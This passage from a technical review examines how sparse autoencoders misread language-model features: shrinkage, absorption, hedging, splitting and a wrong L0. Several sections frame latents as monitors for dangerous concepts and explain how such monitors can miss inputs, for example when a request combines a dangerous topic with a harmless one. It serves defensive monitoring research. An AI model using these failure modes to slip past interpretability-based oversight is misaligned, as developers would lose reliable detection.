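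Unlike Zou's weights, these depend on each latent's running average over all tokens, which is low if the latent is weak but also if it is strong and rarely fires. Any latent whose average is below a hundredth of the reference gets the maximum weight of 10, and a latent for a rare danger would very likely fall below that threshold. At least 95% of latents have a weight of 1 or more, so at the same λ they are penalized at least as heavily as under a plain L1 penalty.

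Chaudhry and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their weights remove shrinkage and recover the correct support, meaning the set of latents that are ever active. The theorem therefore separates real features from dead latents but does not cover which features are present on a given token. In the limit they analyse, the L1 penalty on every real feature vanishes, which also removes the pressure to use few latents per token. They also prove that when the activation changes, the optimal latents change by at most 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times as much. With their λ₂ of 0.0001, that factor is about 35, which still permits large jumps.

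In their synthetic tests, each activation was a sum of 16 directions out of 1,024, in 256 dimensions. When the directions were independent, all methods worked reasonably well. The adaptive elastic net had no dead latents (latents that never fire over a long stretch of training), but it reconstructed the activations slightly less well. The researchers then added a large shared component to all the directions, so that any two had an expected inner product of 0.9. Most adaptive lasso runs then ended up with fewer than two active latents. The main comparison was with TopK, an SAE design that keeps only the k largest latents and needs no L1 penalty. The table includes results for these overlapping directions and for the two language models, Pythia 70M and Llama 3.1 8B. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures.

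| Test | Approximate L0 | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, adaptive elastic net | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, adaptive elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, overlap 0.9 | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Synthetic, overlap 0.9 | 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 0.547 | 0.665 |
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
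| Pythia 70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

On language models, the adaptive elastic net usually kept more latents alive than TopK but always reconstructed activations less accurately. On Llama, it explained less variance with about 126 active latents than TopK did with 32. The comparison of dead latents is biased in the elastic net's favour, because Chaudhry and colleagues trained TopK without the auxiliary loss that developers normally add to revive dead latents.

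Their evidence on shrinkage is weaker still. On Pythia, the plain L1 SAE lost about 25% of the magnitude at an L0 of 22. At an L0 of about 128, reconstructions kept 87.6% of the original magnitude with the adaptive elastic net and 95.4% with TopK. These figures describe whole reconstructions, not single latents, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that an imperfect reconstruction is smaller than the original even without shrinkage. A rough correction is to compare each figure with the square root of the explained variance, which is 92% for the adaptive elastic net and 95% for TopK. By that estimate, the adaptive elastic net still has about 5% shrinkage and TopK has almost none.

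Chaudhry and colleagues' method spread activity more evenly across latents on Pythia, where the busiest tenth accounted for 48% of the activity, compared with 86% for TopK. They attribute this to a heavier penalty on frequently active latents, but their formula gives those latents lower weights, so something else must be the cause. They didn't test whether any latent had become a better detector of a concept. They knew the true strengths in the synthetic data, but reported no comparison between those and the latents.

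### Reweighting the reconstruction error

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) left the sparsity penalty out of their analysis and still found what they call feature shrinking. In one of their examples, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the second and third point in opposite directions. The SAE outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0. No correction described here can recover the original strengths, because both sets of strengths produce exactly the same activation. The loss happens in the language model's own representation, before the SAE is applied.

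Their remedy weights the reconstruction error in each dimension of the activation, giving less weight to dimensions that mix many features. Since they cannot observe the mixing, they use variance as a proxy. In synthetic tests with 20-dimensional activations and 200 latents, the weighting brought the latents closer to the true features when many features were active at once.

They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, then had one language model describe each latent and another use the description to predict when the latent would fire. Reweighting raised the accuracy of these predictions by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers, with gains ranging from 0.8 to 6.9 points. A latent that is easier to describe is easier to choose for a monitor, but the score doesn't measure whether the latent's activation strength is any more accurate.

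### When the dictionary is learned

In ordinary regression the variables are known, and more data means more measurements of the same coefficients. An SAE has a new set of coefficients for every token and only n numbers from which to estimate them. Training on another billion tokens may improve the dictionary, but it adds no measurements of the token a monitor is reading. The oracle theorems concern the limit as the number of measurements grows, but for a single token that number is fixed at n.

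Linear independence fails when there are more directions than dimensions. Zhang's weaker condition, which concerns only small sets of directions, could still hold, but near-duplicates violate it. When Chaudhry and colleagues trained dictionaries for Llama, the highest inner product between two directions was 1.000 with TopK. With their own method, it rose from 0.585 to 0.989 as they allowed more active latents. If both members of a pair at 0.989 are in the support, a refit multiplies the noise in each reading by almost 7.

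A refit is practical when the active directions are well separated. For 128 active latents in 4,096 dimensions, building and solving the equations takes under a tenth of the multiplications that an encoder with 131,072 latents needs to process the same token. The refit also works with whichever latents the encoder activates, so a developer could add it to a finished SAE without retraining it.

Refitting by least squares assumes that the dictionary is correct. Suppose a learned direction has an inner product of 0.9 with the true one. For a feature of strength 1 that is active alone, the refit gives a coefficient of 0.9 and leaves an error of length 0.44, part of which other latents in the support may absorb. A confidence interval would not reveal the problem, because it accounts only for random noise. If the dictionary has no direction for the feature, neither refitting nor debiasing can add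 one.

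## Why a sparsity penalty lets a specific feature replace a general one

The statistical corrections adjust the strengths that a penalty distorts, but they don't change the dictionary, which is where absorption occurs. Absorption arises when a general feature is present whenever a specific one is, as dishonesty is in every case of forgery. The latent for the general feature can then be exactly zero even when the feature is at full strength.

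### Two latents or one

Let the perpendicular unit vectors f₁ and f₂ be the directions of the general and specific features. Each feature has strength 1 when present, and the specific feature never appears without the general one. If we ignore all other features, an activation is therefore 0, f₁ or f₁ + f₂.

A monitor needs a dictionary that contains f₁ and f₂. This dictionary codes f₁ + f₂ with two latents of 1, so L0 is 2 and the L1 norm is 2. A second dictionary could keep f₁ but replace f₂ with the combined direction (f₁ + f₂)/√2. It codes the same activation with a single latent of √2, so L0 is 1 and the L1 norm is about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, and both code f₁ alone with one latent of 1. The second therefore has a lower sparsity penalty when the two features appear together and the same penalty otherwise, but its latent for the general feature, f₁, is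 zero on the inputs where both appear.

A one-step encoder can produce these readings without any offsets. The general latent needs the encoder weights f₁ − f₂, which give 1 on f₁ and 0 on f₁ + f₂. The combined latent needs √2f₂, which gives 0 and √2 on the same two inputs. The −f₂ term in the general latent's encoder turns that latent off when the specific feature is present, even though its decoder direction is still exactly f₁.

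When feature strengths vary, the general latent may fire weakly rather than not at all. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this partial absorption. If the general feature has strength s₁ and the specific one s₂, the general latent in the second dictionary activates at about max(s₁ − s₂, 0) when λ is small. For example, dishonesty at strength 1 with forgery at 0.8 would give an activation of about 0.2, and a more blatant forgery would lower it further.

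### Why correcting the strengths does not help

Unlike shrinkage, absorption does not disappear as λ goes to zero, because when features are perfectly nested, the combined direction lowers the penalty at any λ above zero without reducing accuracy.

An L0 penalty causes no shrinkage, but it is still higher when two latents are active where one would do. A TopK SAE allows only k active latents, so using one latent instead of two for a pair of features leaves another free to represent something else. With k = 1, the correct dictionary would leave an error of length 1 on f₁ + f₂, while the absorbing one would leave none. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a TopK-type SAE trained on synthetic data.

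Refitting the strengths does not undo absorption, because the error is in the dictionary. In the absorbing dictionary, f₁ + f₂ can be written in only one way, as √2 times the combined direction plus zero times the general direction f₁. Least squares therefore gives the general latent a coefficient of zero even if the developer adds it to the support by hand, and the debiased lasso also gives it zero.

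The information is still in the latents, though. The combined direction has an inner product of 0.71 with f₁, so when the general feature is present, the general latent plus 0.71 times the combined latent equals 1, with or without the specific feature. A developer who knew which latents had absorbed the general feature could set an alarm on such a sum. Without that knowledge, the developer could add up all latents, each weighted by its direction's inner product with f₁. But apart from a constant, that sum is the projection of the whole reconstruction onto f₁, so it works like a linear probe and picks up interference from every overlapping direction.

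Absorption reduces the loss by less if the specific feature sometimes appears alone, because the combined direction reconstructs f₂ badly. Suppose the SAE must choose between the two dictionaries and codes every input optimally. At λ = 0.2, absorption gives the lower average loss as long as the specific feature appears alone less than about half as often as it appears with the general one. At λ = 0.02, the threshold falls from about half to about 5%. A lighter penalty therefore protects loosely nested features from absorption, but not strictly nested ones.

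### The published proof

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss, using a parameter δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The general latent has encoder weights f₁ − δf₂ and decoder direction f₁. The specific latent has encoder weights f₂ and decoder direction f₂ + δf₁.

On f₁ alone, the latents are 1 and 0. On f₁ + f₂ they are 1 − δ and 1, and the decoder returns

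(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ. If both features appear together with probability p₁₁ and the general one appears alone with probability p₁₀, the average L1 norm is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

This falls at a rate of p₁₁ as δ rises, so gradient descent on the L1 penalty pushes δ toward 1.

The proof assumes that all features are perpendicular and always have strength 1, that the specific feature never appears alone, and that the encoder has no offsets. It also lets the specific latent's decoder direction grow to a length of √(1 + δ²), which breaks the rule that all directions have length one and exaggerates the saving. With that direction scaled back to length one, the L1 norm on f₁ + f₂ is

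1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

When both features are present, absorption lowers the L1 norm from 2 to 1.41, so the sparsity penalty still favors it. If the general feature is present on 25% of tokens and the specific one on 5%, full absorption lowers the average L1 norm from 0.30 to 0.27, whereas the published formula gives 0.25.

The argument is weaker for an exact L0 penalty. L0 on the joint input is 2 for every δ below 1 and drops to 1 only at δ = 1, so full absorption lowers the penalty, but partial absorption gives no reduction that could guide training toward it. The proof also compares only SAEs that differ in δ, so it does not rule out a quite different solution with a lower loss that keeps both latents intact.

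*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) largely closes that gap for L1 dictionary learning with ideal latents. When each latent is rescaled to have mean 0 and minimum −1, Dorrell proves that at any local optimum, the negative of the cosine between two latents' directions must lie within the range of values that one latent takes while the other is off. If a dictionary has a latent for dogs and another for labradors, the labrador latent is always off when the dog latent is off, so it takes only the value −1 there and the cosine must be 1. Two strictly nested latents can therefore coexist only if their directions are identical.

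Dorrell tested this on an SAE for the small language model GPT-2 and found no violation among about 3,700 latents on the kind of text used to train it. But the test is easy to pass. If two latents have perpendicular directions, the pair passes as long as the specific latent fires at or above its average value on a single token where the general one is off. On French and German Wikipedia and on code, some pairs violated the condition, and these tended to be nested. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a latent for words like "as" was. A developer who maps which latents fire together on English prose therefore can't assume that the same pattern holds on other kinds of text.

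*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) derives absorption without a sparsity penalty. It shows that training can get stuck where one latent responds to border collies and another to all other breeds, because neither the encoder nor the decoder can lower the error by changing alone. But the result also covers many other mixtures of features, so it doesn't explain why SAEs would favour absorption. It also relies on an approximation that ignores inputs with several features, which the sparsity-penalty argument depends on.

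### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, several specific latents in a larger SAE replace a general latent in a smaller one. For example, a latent for mathematics might be replaced by separate latents for algebra and geometry. The sparsity penalty favors this replacement too. If a general feature always occurs with exactly one of m specific features, then m directions, each combining the general feature with one specific feature, can code every such input with one active latent, and a separate general direction is unnecessary.

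Splitting is easier for a developer to handle than absorption, since the developer can monitor all m latents together once they have been found. Dorrell describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others". For example, a dictionary might have latents for labradors, for poodles and for all remaining dogs. The last looks like a latent for dogs in general, because it fires only on dogs.

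The exceptions are likely to be subtypes common enough in the SAE's training data to have their own latents. For example, a general latent for dishonesty might fail to activate on a common kind of fraud but still activate on an unusual one.

A larger dictionary allows more of these replacements. The length of a sum of vectors is never more than the sum of their lengths, so any two features that appear together would incur a lower sparsity penalty if they had a combined direction of their own. Dorrell shows that with an unlimited dictionary, one direction per data point is among the optimal solutions. Nested features are especially prone to replacement because the combined direction can replace the specific one, so the SAE needs no extra latent.

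### Feature hedging

Making the dictionary smaller causes a different error, called hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that an SAE with too few latents mixes a feature it has no room for into the latent of a correlated one. This can happen whether or not the features are nested, and it is caused by the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty.

Suppose an SAE has one latent for the two nested features above, with the general one present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%. If the latent's direction is f₁, the SAE misses the specific feature entirely, and the average squared error is 0.05. Tilting the direction slightly toward f₂ adds a small error on the 20% of inputs with only the general feature, but reduces the larger error on the 5% with both. The best direction has 0.24 times as much f₂ as f₁ and lowers the average error to 0.038.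 In an experiment with these frequencies, the trained latent's encoder and decoder both had about a quarter as much f₂ as f₁.

They also varied the correlation:

- When the features were independent, the latent learned f₁ correctly, but the decoder's offset picked up some of f₂.
- When they were positively correlated but not nested, hedging appeared under a light L1 penalty and disappeared under a heavier one. Mixing in f₂ makes the latent fire more often, which the penalty discourages.
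- When they were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of f₂, and a heavier penalty did not help.
- A heavier penalty did not help with nested features either, since the latent fires no more often when it includes f₂.

The table gives the general latent's reading in each situation, with both features at strength 1. The shrinkage column assumes the correct dictionary and λ = 0.2, and the other two columns leave out shrinkage.

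| Features present | Correct reading | Shrinkage | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.97 |
| General and specific | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Specific only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |

When the features are positively correlated, the main risk hedging poses to an alarm is false positives, but when they are negatively correlated, hedging lowers the alarm's reading on inputs that contain both features.

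To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training with and without the additions. If an old latent had been hedging, its direction should move once the other feature gets its own latent. They measured how far the old directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the movement within the space spanned by 64 random directions. In one SAE, a new latent for web-page style sheets took the largest component from an old latent for the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link style sheets.

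On Gemma, the measure was much higher for dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than for larger ones, but it never reached zero, even at 65,536 latents. However, random directions are a lenient baseline. Old and new latents both tend to lie where activations vary most, so some of the overlap could arise without hedging. The trend with dictionary size is therefore better evidence of hedging than the nonzero values are.

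An earlier post from the same project, also titled *Feature Hedging*, tried switching partway through training from the squared error to the unsquared length of the error, which punishes rare large errors less. This removed hedging in small synthetic tests with weak correlations but made no clear difference on language models.

Developers therefore can't avoid absorption just by using fewer latents. Matryoshka SAEs, which require small groups of latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, reduce absorption but increase hedging. Limiting how many latents can fire has a similar effect to limiting how many exist. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, report that an SAE fails to separate the underlying features when its L0 is set incorrectly. The post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* interprets an L0 that is too low as another cause of hedging.

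### When a parent replaces its children

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for the reverse of the usual case. It examines when a single latent for a parent concept, such as fruit, replaces separate latents for apple, banana and pear. A monitor for fruit would still work, but monitors for the individual fruits would be lost.

In their model, the parent direction v has length one, and each of K children has the direction v + αrᵢ. The directions rᵢ have length one and are perpendicular to v and to each other, so α measures how much a child differs from the parent. Each child is present independently with probability p. When a set S of k children is present, the activation is

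x = kv + α · (sum of rᵢ over S)

The loss is the squared error plus λ for every active latent, so λ here is the price of an L0 penalty. Coding each child separately gives no error and costs λk. Coding only the parent, with a latent of k, leaves a squared error of α²k and costs λ. The parent is cheaper when α²k + λ is below λk, which means when λ exceeds

λ_c = α²k/(k − 1)

For example, with α = 0.5 and four children present, the threshold for λ is 0.33. At λ = 0.4, the loss is 1.6 with separate latents and 1.4 with the parent alone. With one child present, using the parent alone never gives the lower loss.

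The formula compares only these two strategies. Zhang and colleagues also considered using the parent together with some of the rᵢ, and showed that such a mixture never beats both strategies at once. But a dictionary with room for a separate direction for every combination of children would beat both, because each input would incur a penalty of only λ and no error.

They checked the threshold in 30 synthetic settings with different values of K and α. In each, they found the λ at which the parent began to give a lower loss on at least half of the samples with two or more children present. The formula, using the most common value of k, was off by at most 5.3%. This check compared the losses of the two strategies without using an SAE, and it shows that the most common k is a good approximation to a random k. When they trained TopK SAEs in 16 settings, the switch came within one step of the predicted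 budget in 12. The other four all had 16 children, and there the SAEs kept a parent direction alongside directions for individual children.

The evidence from the language model Pythia-160m is mixed. The researchers preregistered a test on 50 families of words from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower between a family's estimated threshold and the share of its words with the same strongest latent, because a higher threshold should make it harder for a parent to take over. The correlation was +0.41. They attribute this to family size, because in a small family one latent is more likely to be the strongest for many of the words by chance.

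Another measure, developed later, compares how well the SAE's decoder directions match the family's shared direction and the directions of its individual words. With family size held constant, its correlation with the threshold was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. On new families, with the method fixed beforehand, the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. Random groupings of words did not reproduce these correlations.

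When family size is held constant, though, the estimated threshold depends only on how much the words in a family differ, so the correlation means that the SAE represents the shared direction relatively better in families of similar words. That could be true of any dictionary that fits the activations well, even if no threshold governs what it learns. Adding the parent direction to the model's activations made the model favour the parent category, but adding a child direction had an equally large effect.

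Hedging changes a latent's encoder and decoder directions in the same way, so a high cosine between them doesn't rule it out. The median cosine of 0.94 that Zhang and colleagues also cite for the relevant latents therefore doesn't show that hedging can't explain their results. A mismatch between the two directions is a sign of absorption in the usual sense. In the example with f₁ and f₂, full absorption gives a cosine of 0.71 for both latents.

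## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

When a latent stays at zero on a language model's activation, the feature may be absent or the SAE may have missed it, and researchers have no list of the true features to check against. With synthetic data, they have this list because they choose the feature directions themselves. They draw at random which features are present and how strongly, then add them up to make each activation. The SAE trains only on these sums. Researchers can then compare the directions it learned, when each latent fires and how strongly with the true features.

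An experiment on synthetic data with known features can prove that an SAE makes a certain error under stated conditions, but it cannot show how often those conditions hold in a language model.

### Refitting the strengths

Bal's audit of July 2026 starts from a small network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. Each feature is present on 5% of inputs, with a strength between 0 and 1, and training penalizes errors on some features more than on others. The network dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22 well. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations.

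To measure shrinkage, Bal repeated a test by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI that refits the strengths of only the latents the encoder activated, keeping those strengths nonnegative. The table compares an L1 SAE and a TopK SAE, each with about four active latents, on 5,000 new activations.

| SAE | Average change in active latents | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK | −0.05% | 64.8% |

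The L1 readings were therefore about 18% below the refitted ones. The TopK autoencoder has no penalty, and its readings were not low overall. Refitting still removed almost two thirds of its error, so many individual readings must have been wrong, some too high and others too low. The amortisation gap is the likely cause. A developer can't correct errors in both directions by moving a threshold.

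Bal knew the true strengths but only compared the readings before and after the refit, and the refit relies on the learned directions being correct. At this sparsity, the L1 SAEs had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 to the true one for only 77% of the 22 features, while the TopK SAEs had one for all of them. The 22.5% figure is good evidence of shrinkage, but it doesn't measure how far the readings were from the true strengths.

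Accurate reconstruction did not mean that a dictionary was good, either. TopK SAEs with 13 active latents had about a thirtieth of the reconstruction error of those with four, but matched only 11% of the features. On average, only about one of the 22 features was present at a time, so most of the 13 active latents had no separate feature to represent.

### Close matches that never fire

The two silent matches mentioned earlier came from the TopK SAE with four active latents. Both matched latents had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with their features but never fired for them, even though Bal presented each feature alone 500 times.

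This happened because the small network stored features 1 and 8 in almost exactly opposite directions (cosine −0.9998), which saves space when two features rarely appear together. One latent pointed along feature 1 and fired every time that feature was present. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the cosine, as such tests often do, so it also matched this latent to feature 8. When feature 8 is present, the encoder computes a negative number for the latent and the cutoff turns it into zero. Features 0 and 5 were the other such pair.

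Bal concludes that better training cannot remove this failure, since a more accurate dictionary only brings the match closer to perfect. But the audit tested only the closest latent for each feature, and another of the 128 latents may point the opposite way and fire for feature 8 as it should. That seems likely, because a latent whose value is never negative can't rebuild an activation pointing away from its direction. If feature 8's direction has length one, missing it would add about 0.017 to the average squared error, more than the total error of about 0.011 in Bal's comparable SAEs. The fault may then lie mostly in the matching, and keeping the sign of the cosine would fix it.

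The mismatched latent could still steer the network. When Bal forced it to a negative value, feature 8 rose in the output by 310 times the average change in the other features. A developer who chooses a latent because it steers well could therefore end up with a monitor that never fires.

The higher figure of 17 silent latents, from an SAE with 13 active latents, is weaker evidence because SAEs of that kind matched so few features that most of the 17 cannot have been close matches. In a rerun with stricter control of rounding, 18 features had a close match and three of the matching latents were silent, all because of opposite directions. Bal attributes the change to rounding, but it is hard to believe that rounding raised the share of features matched from about 11% to 82%. Rounding did have a small effect on a Windows build of the same software, where one more feature passed the 0.90 mark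 and its latent stayed silent because it narrowly missed one of the 13 active places.

Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 on 83 concepts, such as beekeeping and cartography. For each concept, Bal wrote eight prompts about it and eight without it, and used the difference between the two sets' average activations as the concept's direction. Only seven concepts had a latent whose cosine with that direction was at least 0.5, and one of those latents never fired. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of such latents that never fire runs from under 1% to 58%. One latent was the closest match for eight unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal leaves open whether that latent has many meanings or the estimated directions are poor.

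### Absorption in small models

Absorption can occur even when no features point in opposite directions. Chanin and colleagues produced it with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an L1 SAE with four latents. The general feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, all at strength 1. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one specific feature could appear only together with the general one, the general latent fell to zero on inputs with both, and the specific latent's reading was 1.42, as expected from the L1 penalty. The researchers then varied the conditions, and the table gives the general latent's reading when every feature present has strength 1.

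| Experiment | General feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly nested, fixed strengths | 0.99 | 0 |
| Strictly nested, general strength varies | 1.14 | 0.20 |
| Specific feature sometimes alone, light penalty | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Specific feature sometimes alone, penalty four times heavier | 0.98 | 0 |

In the second experiment, the general feature's strength varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, which led to partial absorption. When both features are present, the specific latent adds a fixed amount of the general direction, and the general latent adds only the remainder. The general latent's activation was 0.20 when the general feature had strength 1, 0.10 at strength 0.9 and 0 at strength 0.75. A threshold at half the latent's usual activation would miss all three inputs.

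In the last two experiments, the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time. Under the light penalty, the SAE learned a dictionary between the correct one and the absorbing one, with the specific direction tilted partway toward the general feature. A threshold of 0.5 would still have worked in that case, but no threshold would have worked under the heavier penalty.

Similar gaps can appear without any nesting when the SAE has more latents than there are features. An SAE with eight latents, trained on four independent features that were each present on 20% of inputs, used one of its extra latents for a pair of features that happened to occur together. When that latent fired, the latents for the two individual features stayed off.

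Chanin and colleagues removed absorption from these small models by tying the weights, so that each latent used the same direction in the encoder and the decoder. Absorption requires the two directions to differ, as in the earlier example with f₁ and f₂. A tied latent with the combined direction (f₁ + f₂)/√2 would also activate at 0.71 when only the general feature is present. If a correct general latent were active too, the reconstruction would have a squared error of 0.5 on an input that should be easy to reconstruct.

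Tying the encoder weights to the decoder weights makes reconstruction less accurate when feature directions overlap, because the encoder weights cannot be adjusted separately to cancel interference. With 10 features in 9 dimensions, tying still prevented absorption, but the SAE no longer reconstructed the activations exactly.

Tying the encoder and decoder weights also failed to help when the SAE had too few latents. With 20 features and five latents, tied SAEs mixed a general feature into the latents for more specific features, a form of hedging. Tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B still showed absorption or something like it. A language model probably has more features than its SAE has latents, so the small models in which tying worked did not show how it would perform on language models.

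### The wrong number of active latents

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how the L0 setting affects SAEs trained on data with five perpendicular features. Each feature was present on 40% of inputs, so an input had two on average. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents over a batch, so L0 can be fractional.

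With L0 set to 2, the SAE recovered all five features. With L0 set to 1.8, it moved away from the correct dictionary even when training started from it, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature. When the researchers made the correlations negative, the latents picked up a negative amount instead. A latent for a dangerous topic could pick up a negative amount of a harmless topic that rarely appears with it, and then activate only weakly on a request that deliberately combines the two.

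A larger test had 50 features, with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, whereas at 18 many were still correct. Mixing lowered the reconstruction error. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary, so a developer choosing between them by reconstruction error would reject the true dictionary. Raising L0 from 2 to 11 during training left many latents wrong, but lowering it from 20 to 11 did not, which suggests that a developer unsure of the right value should start high.

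The right L0 for a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the decoder. They averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions, since latents that share a feature point in more similar directions. In the test with 50 features, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers built on a few latents worked best near that point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

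The measure is better for detecting an L0 that is too low than for choosing the best one, because its minimum was broad on one Gemma layer. There may be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 on another layer, some latents appeared to fire too often and others too rarely.

### Larger tests

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines these difficulties in one benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a child feature can appear only with its parent and never with a sibling. Features also differ greatly in frequency, and about 34 are present at a time. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, so they must leave out most of the features.

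The researchers scored each latent as a detector of its closest feature, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of firings that are correct) and recall. The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, peaked at an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes reached 0.974. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because a latent counted as firing at any value above zero, while each probe had a threshold tuned for its feature. A developer using a latent as an alarm would also tune its threshold.

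Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, so a low-compute first filter might need a higher L0 than the one with the best F1. Accurate reconstruction was again a misleading sign of good latents. Matching pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but had poor latents. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, so that the feature directions overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed activations better but their latents matched the features less well.

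When feature strengths varied widely, every design's F1 fell, because weak features are hard to tell from interference. In this setting, L1 SAEs learned the most accurate feature directions, a result Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain. They did not score how accurately the SAEs recovered feature strengths, so the benchmark does not show how much shrinkage distorted the L1 SAEs' estimates.

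In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs recovered rare features least well. They drew 3,200 feature directions in 100 dimensions, with frequencies from about 6% down to 0.0003%, and gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and L0. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as recovery, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, which is a problem for a monitor meant to detect a rare danger.

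The percentages are less informative. In 100 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with the closest of 3,200 others, compared with 0.15 in the larger benchmark. Shi and colleagues point out that recovery rates from different data generators and matching rules do not estimate a single common rate.

### What does not carry over to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their benchmark as a minimum test, because an autoencoder design that fails when every feature is a fixed direction is unlikely to work on a real model. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the synthetic data is easier than real data in every respect that matters. Nobody can confirm that without knowing how many features a language model has, how often they occur and how much they overlap.

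The benchmark is probably too easy a test of shrinkage because it draws all directions at random, including those of parent and child features. In a language model, related concepts may well have related directions, which make the errors of an L1 penalty harder to correct. The benchmark also leaves out concepts that cannot be represented along a single direction.

Researchers therefore have to judge language-model SAEs by substitute measures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked three of these measures on the synthetic benchmark by scoring 35 trained SAEs and a perfect one built from the true features. One measure, which tests whether deleting a few latents removes a misleading cue from a classifier, ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones.

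The accuracy of classifiers trained on a few latents followed the quality of the learned directions more closely. But with 16 latents, the classifiers were over 99% accurate for almost every SAE, while the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A combination of latents can therefore detect a feature well even when the dictionary is mediocre, so high accuracy is weak evidence that any one of those latents would work as a monitor on its own.

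## Measured feature strengths in language models, and autoencoders redesigned to correct them

Nobody knows the true strength of any feature in a language model, so researchers estimate shrinkage from the SAE's reconstructions instead.

### Measuring shrinkage

Wright and Sharkey trained L1 SAEs on all six layers of Pythia 70M and divided the length of each reconstruction by the length of the original activation. This norm ratio averaged between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and 0.995 in the last.

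As noted earlier, an imperfect reconstruction is usually shorter than the activation even without shrinkage, so the norm ratio overstates the bias. A feature missing from the dictionary, for example, adds to the length of the activation but not to the length of the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the exact relation. If no common rescaling of the reconstructions would reduce their error, then on average

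‖x‖² = ‖x̂‖² + ‖x − x̂‖²

An unbiased SAE whose error is 19% of the squared length therefore has a norm ratio of about 0.9.

Wright and Sharkey's correction allows a rough estimate of how much of the shortfall was shrinkage. After they retrained the decoder without the L1 penalty, the ratio in the first five layers rose to between 0.92 and 0.98. Dividing each layer's old ratio by its new one gives 0.91 to 0.93, which suggests that the penalty had lowered strengths by 7% to 9%, less than the 11% to 16% suggested by the raw ratio.

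Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed a better measure, the relative reconstruction bias:

γ = mean of ‖x̂‖² / mean of (x̂ · x)

γ is the number by which every reconstruction must be divided to minimise the squared error. It is 1 when there is no bias and below 1 when there is shrinkage. If every reconstruction is exactly 0.8 times the activation, γ is 0.8. If the SAE rebuilds one of two equally strong, perpendicular features correctly and misses the other, γ is 1, although the ratio of the reconstruction's norm to the activation's is 0.71. For L1 SAEs on the neurons of the one-layer language model GELU-1L, γ was below 1 and fell further as λ rose.

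γ is a single number for a whole dictionary, so overestimates in some latents can offset underestimates in others. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) examined individual latents with the refitting test that Bal later repeated on synthetic data. Refitting raised the strengths of active latents on average in L1 SAEs but not in TopK SAEs, where the individual changes were also smaller. It still reduced the error in TopK SAEs, as in Bal's test.

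### Fine-tuning without the penalty

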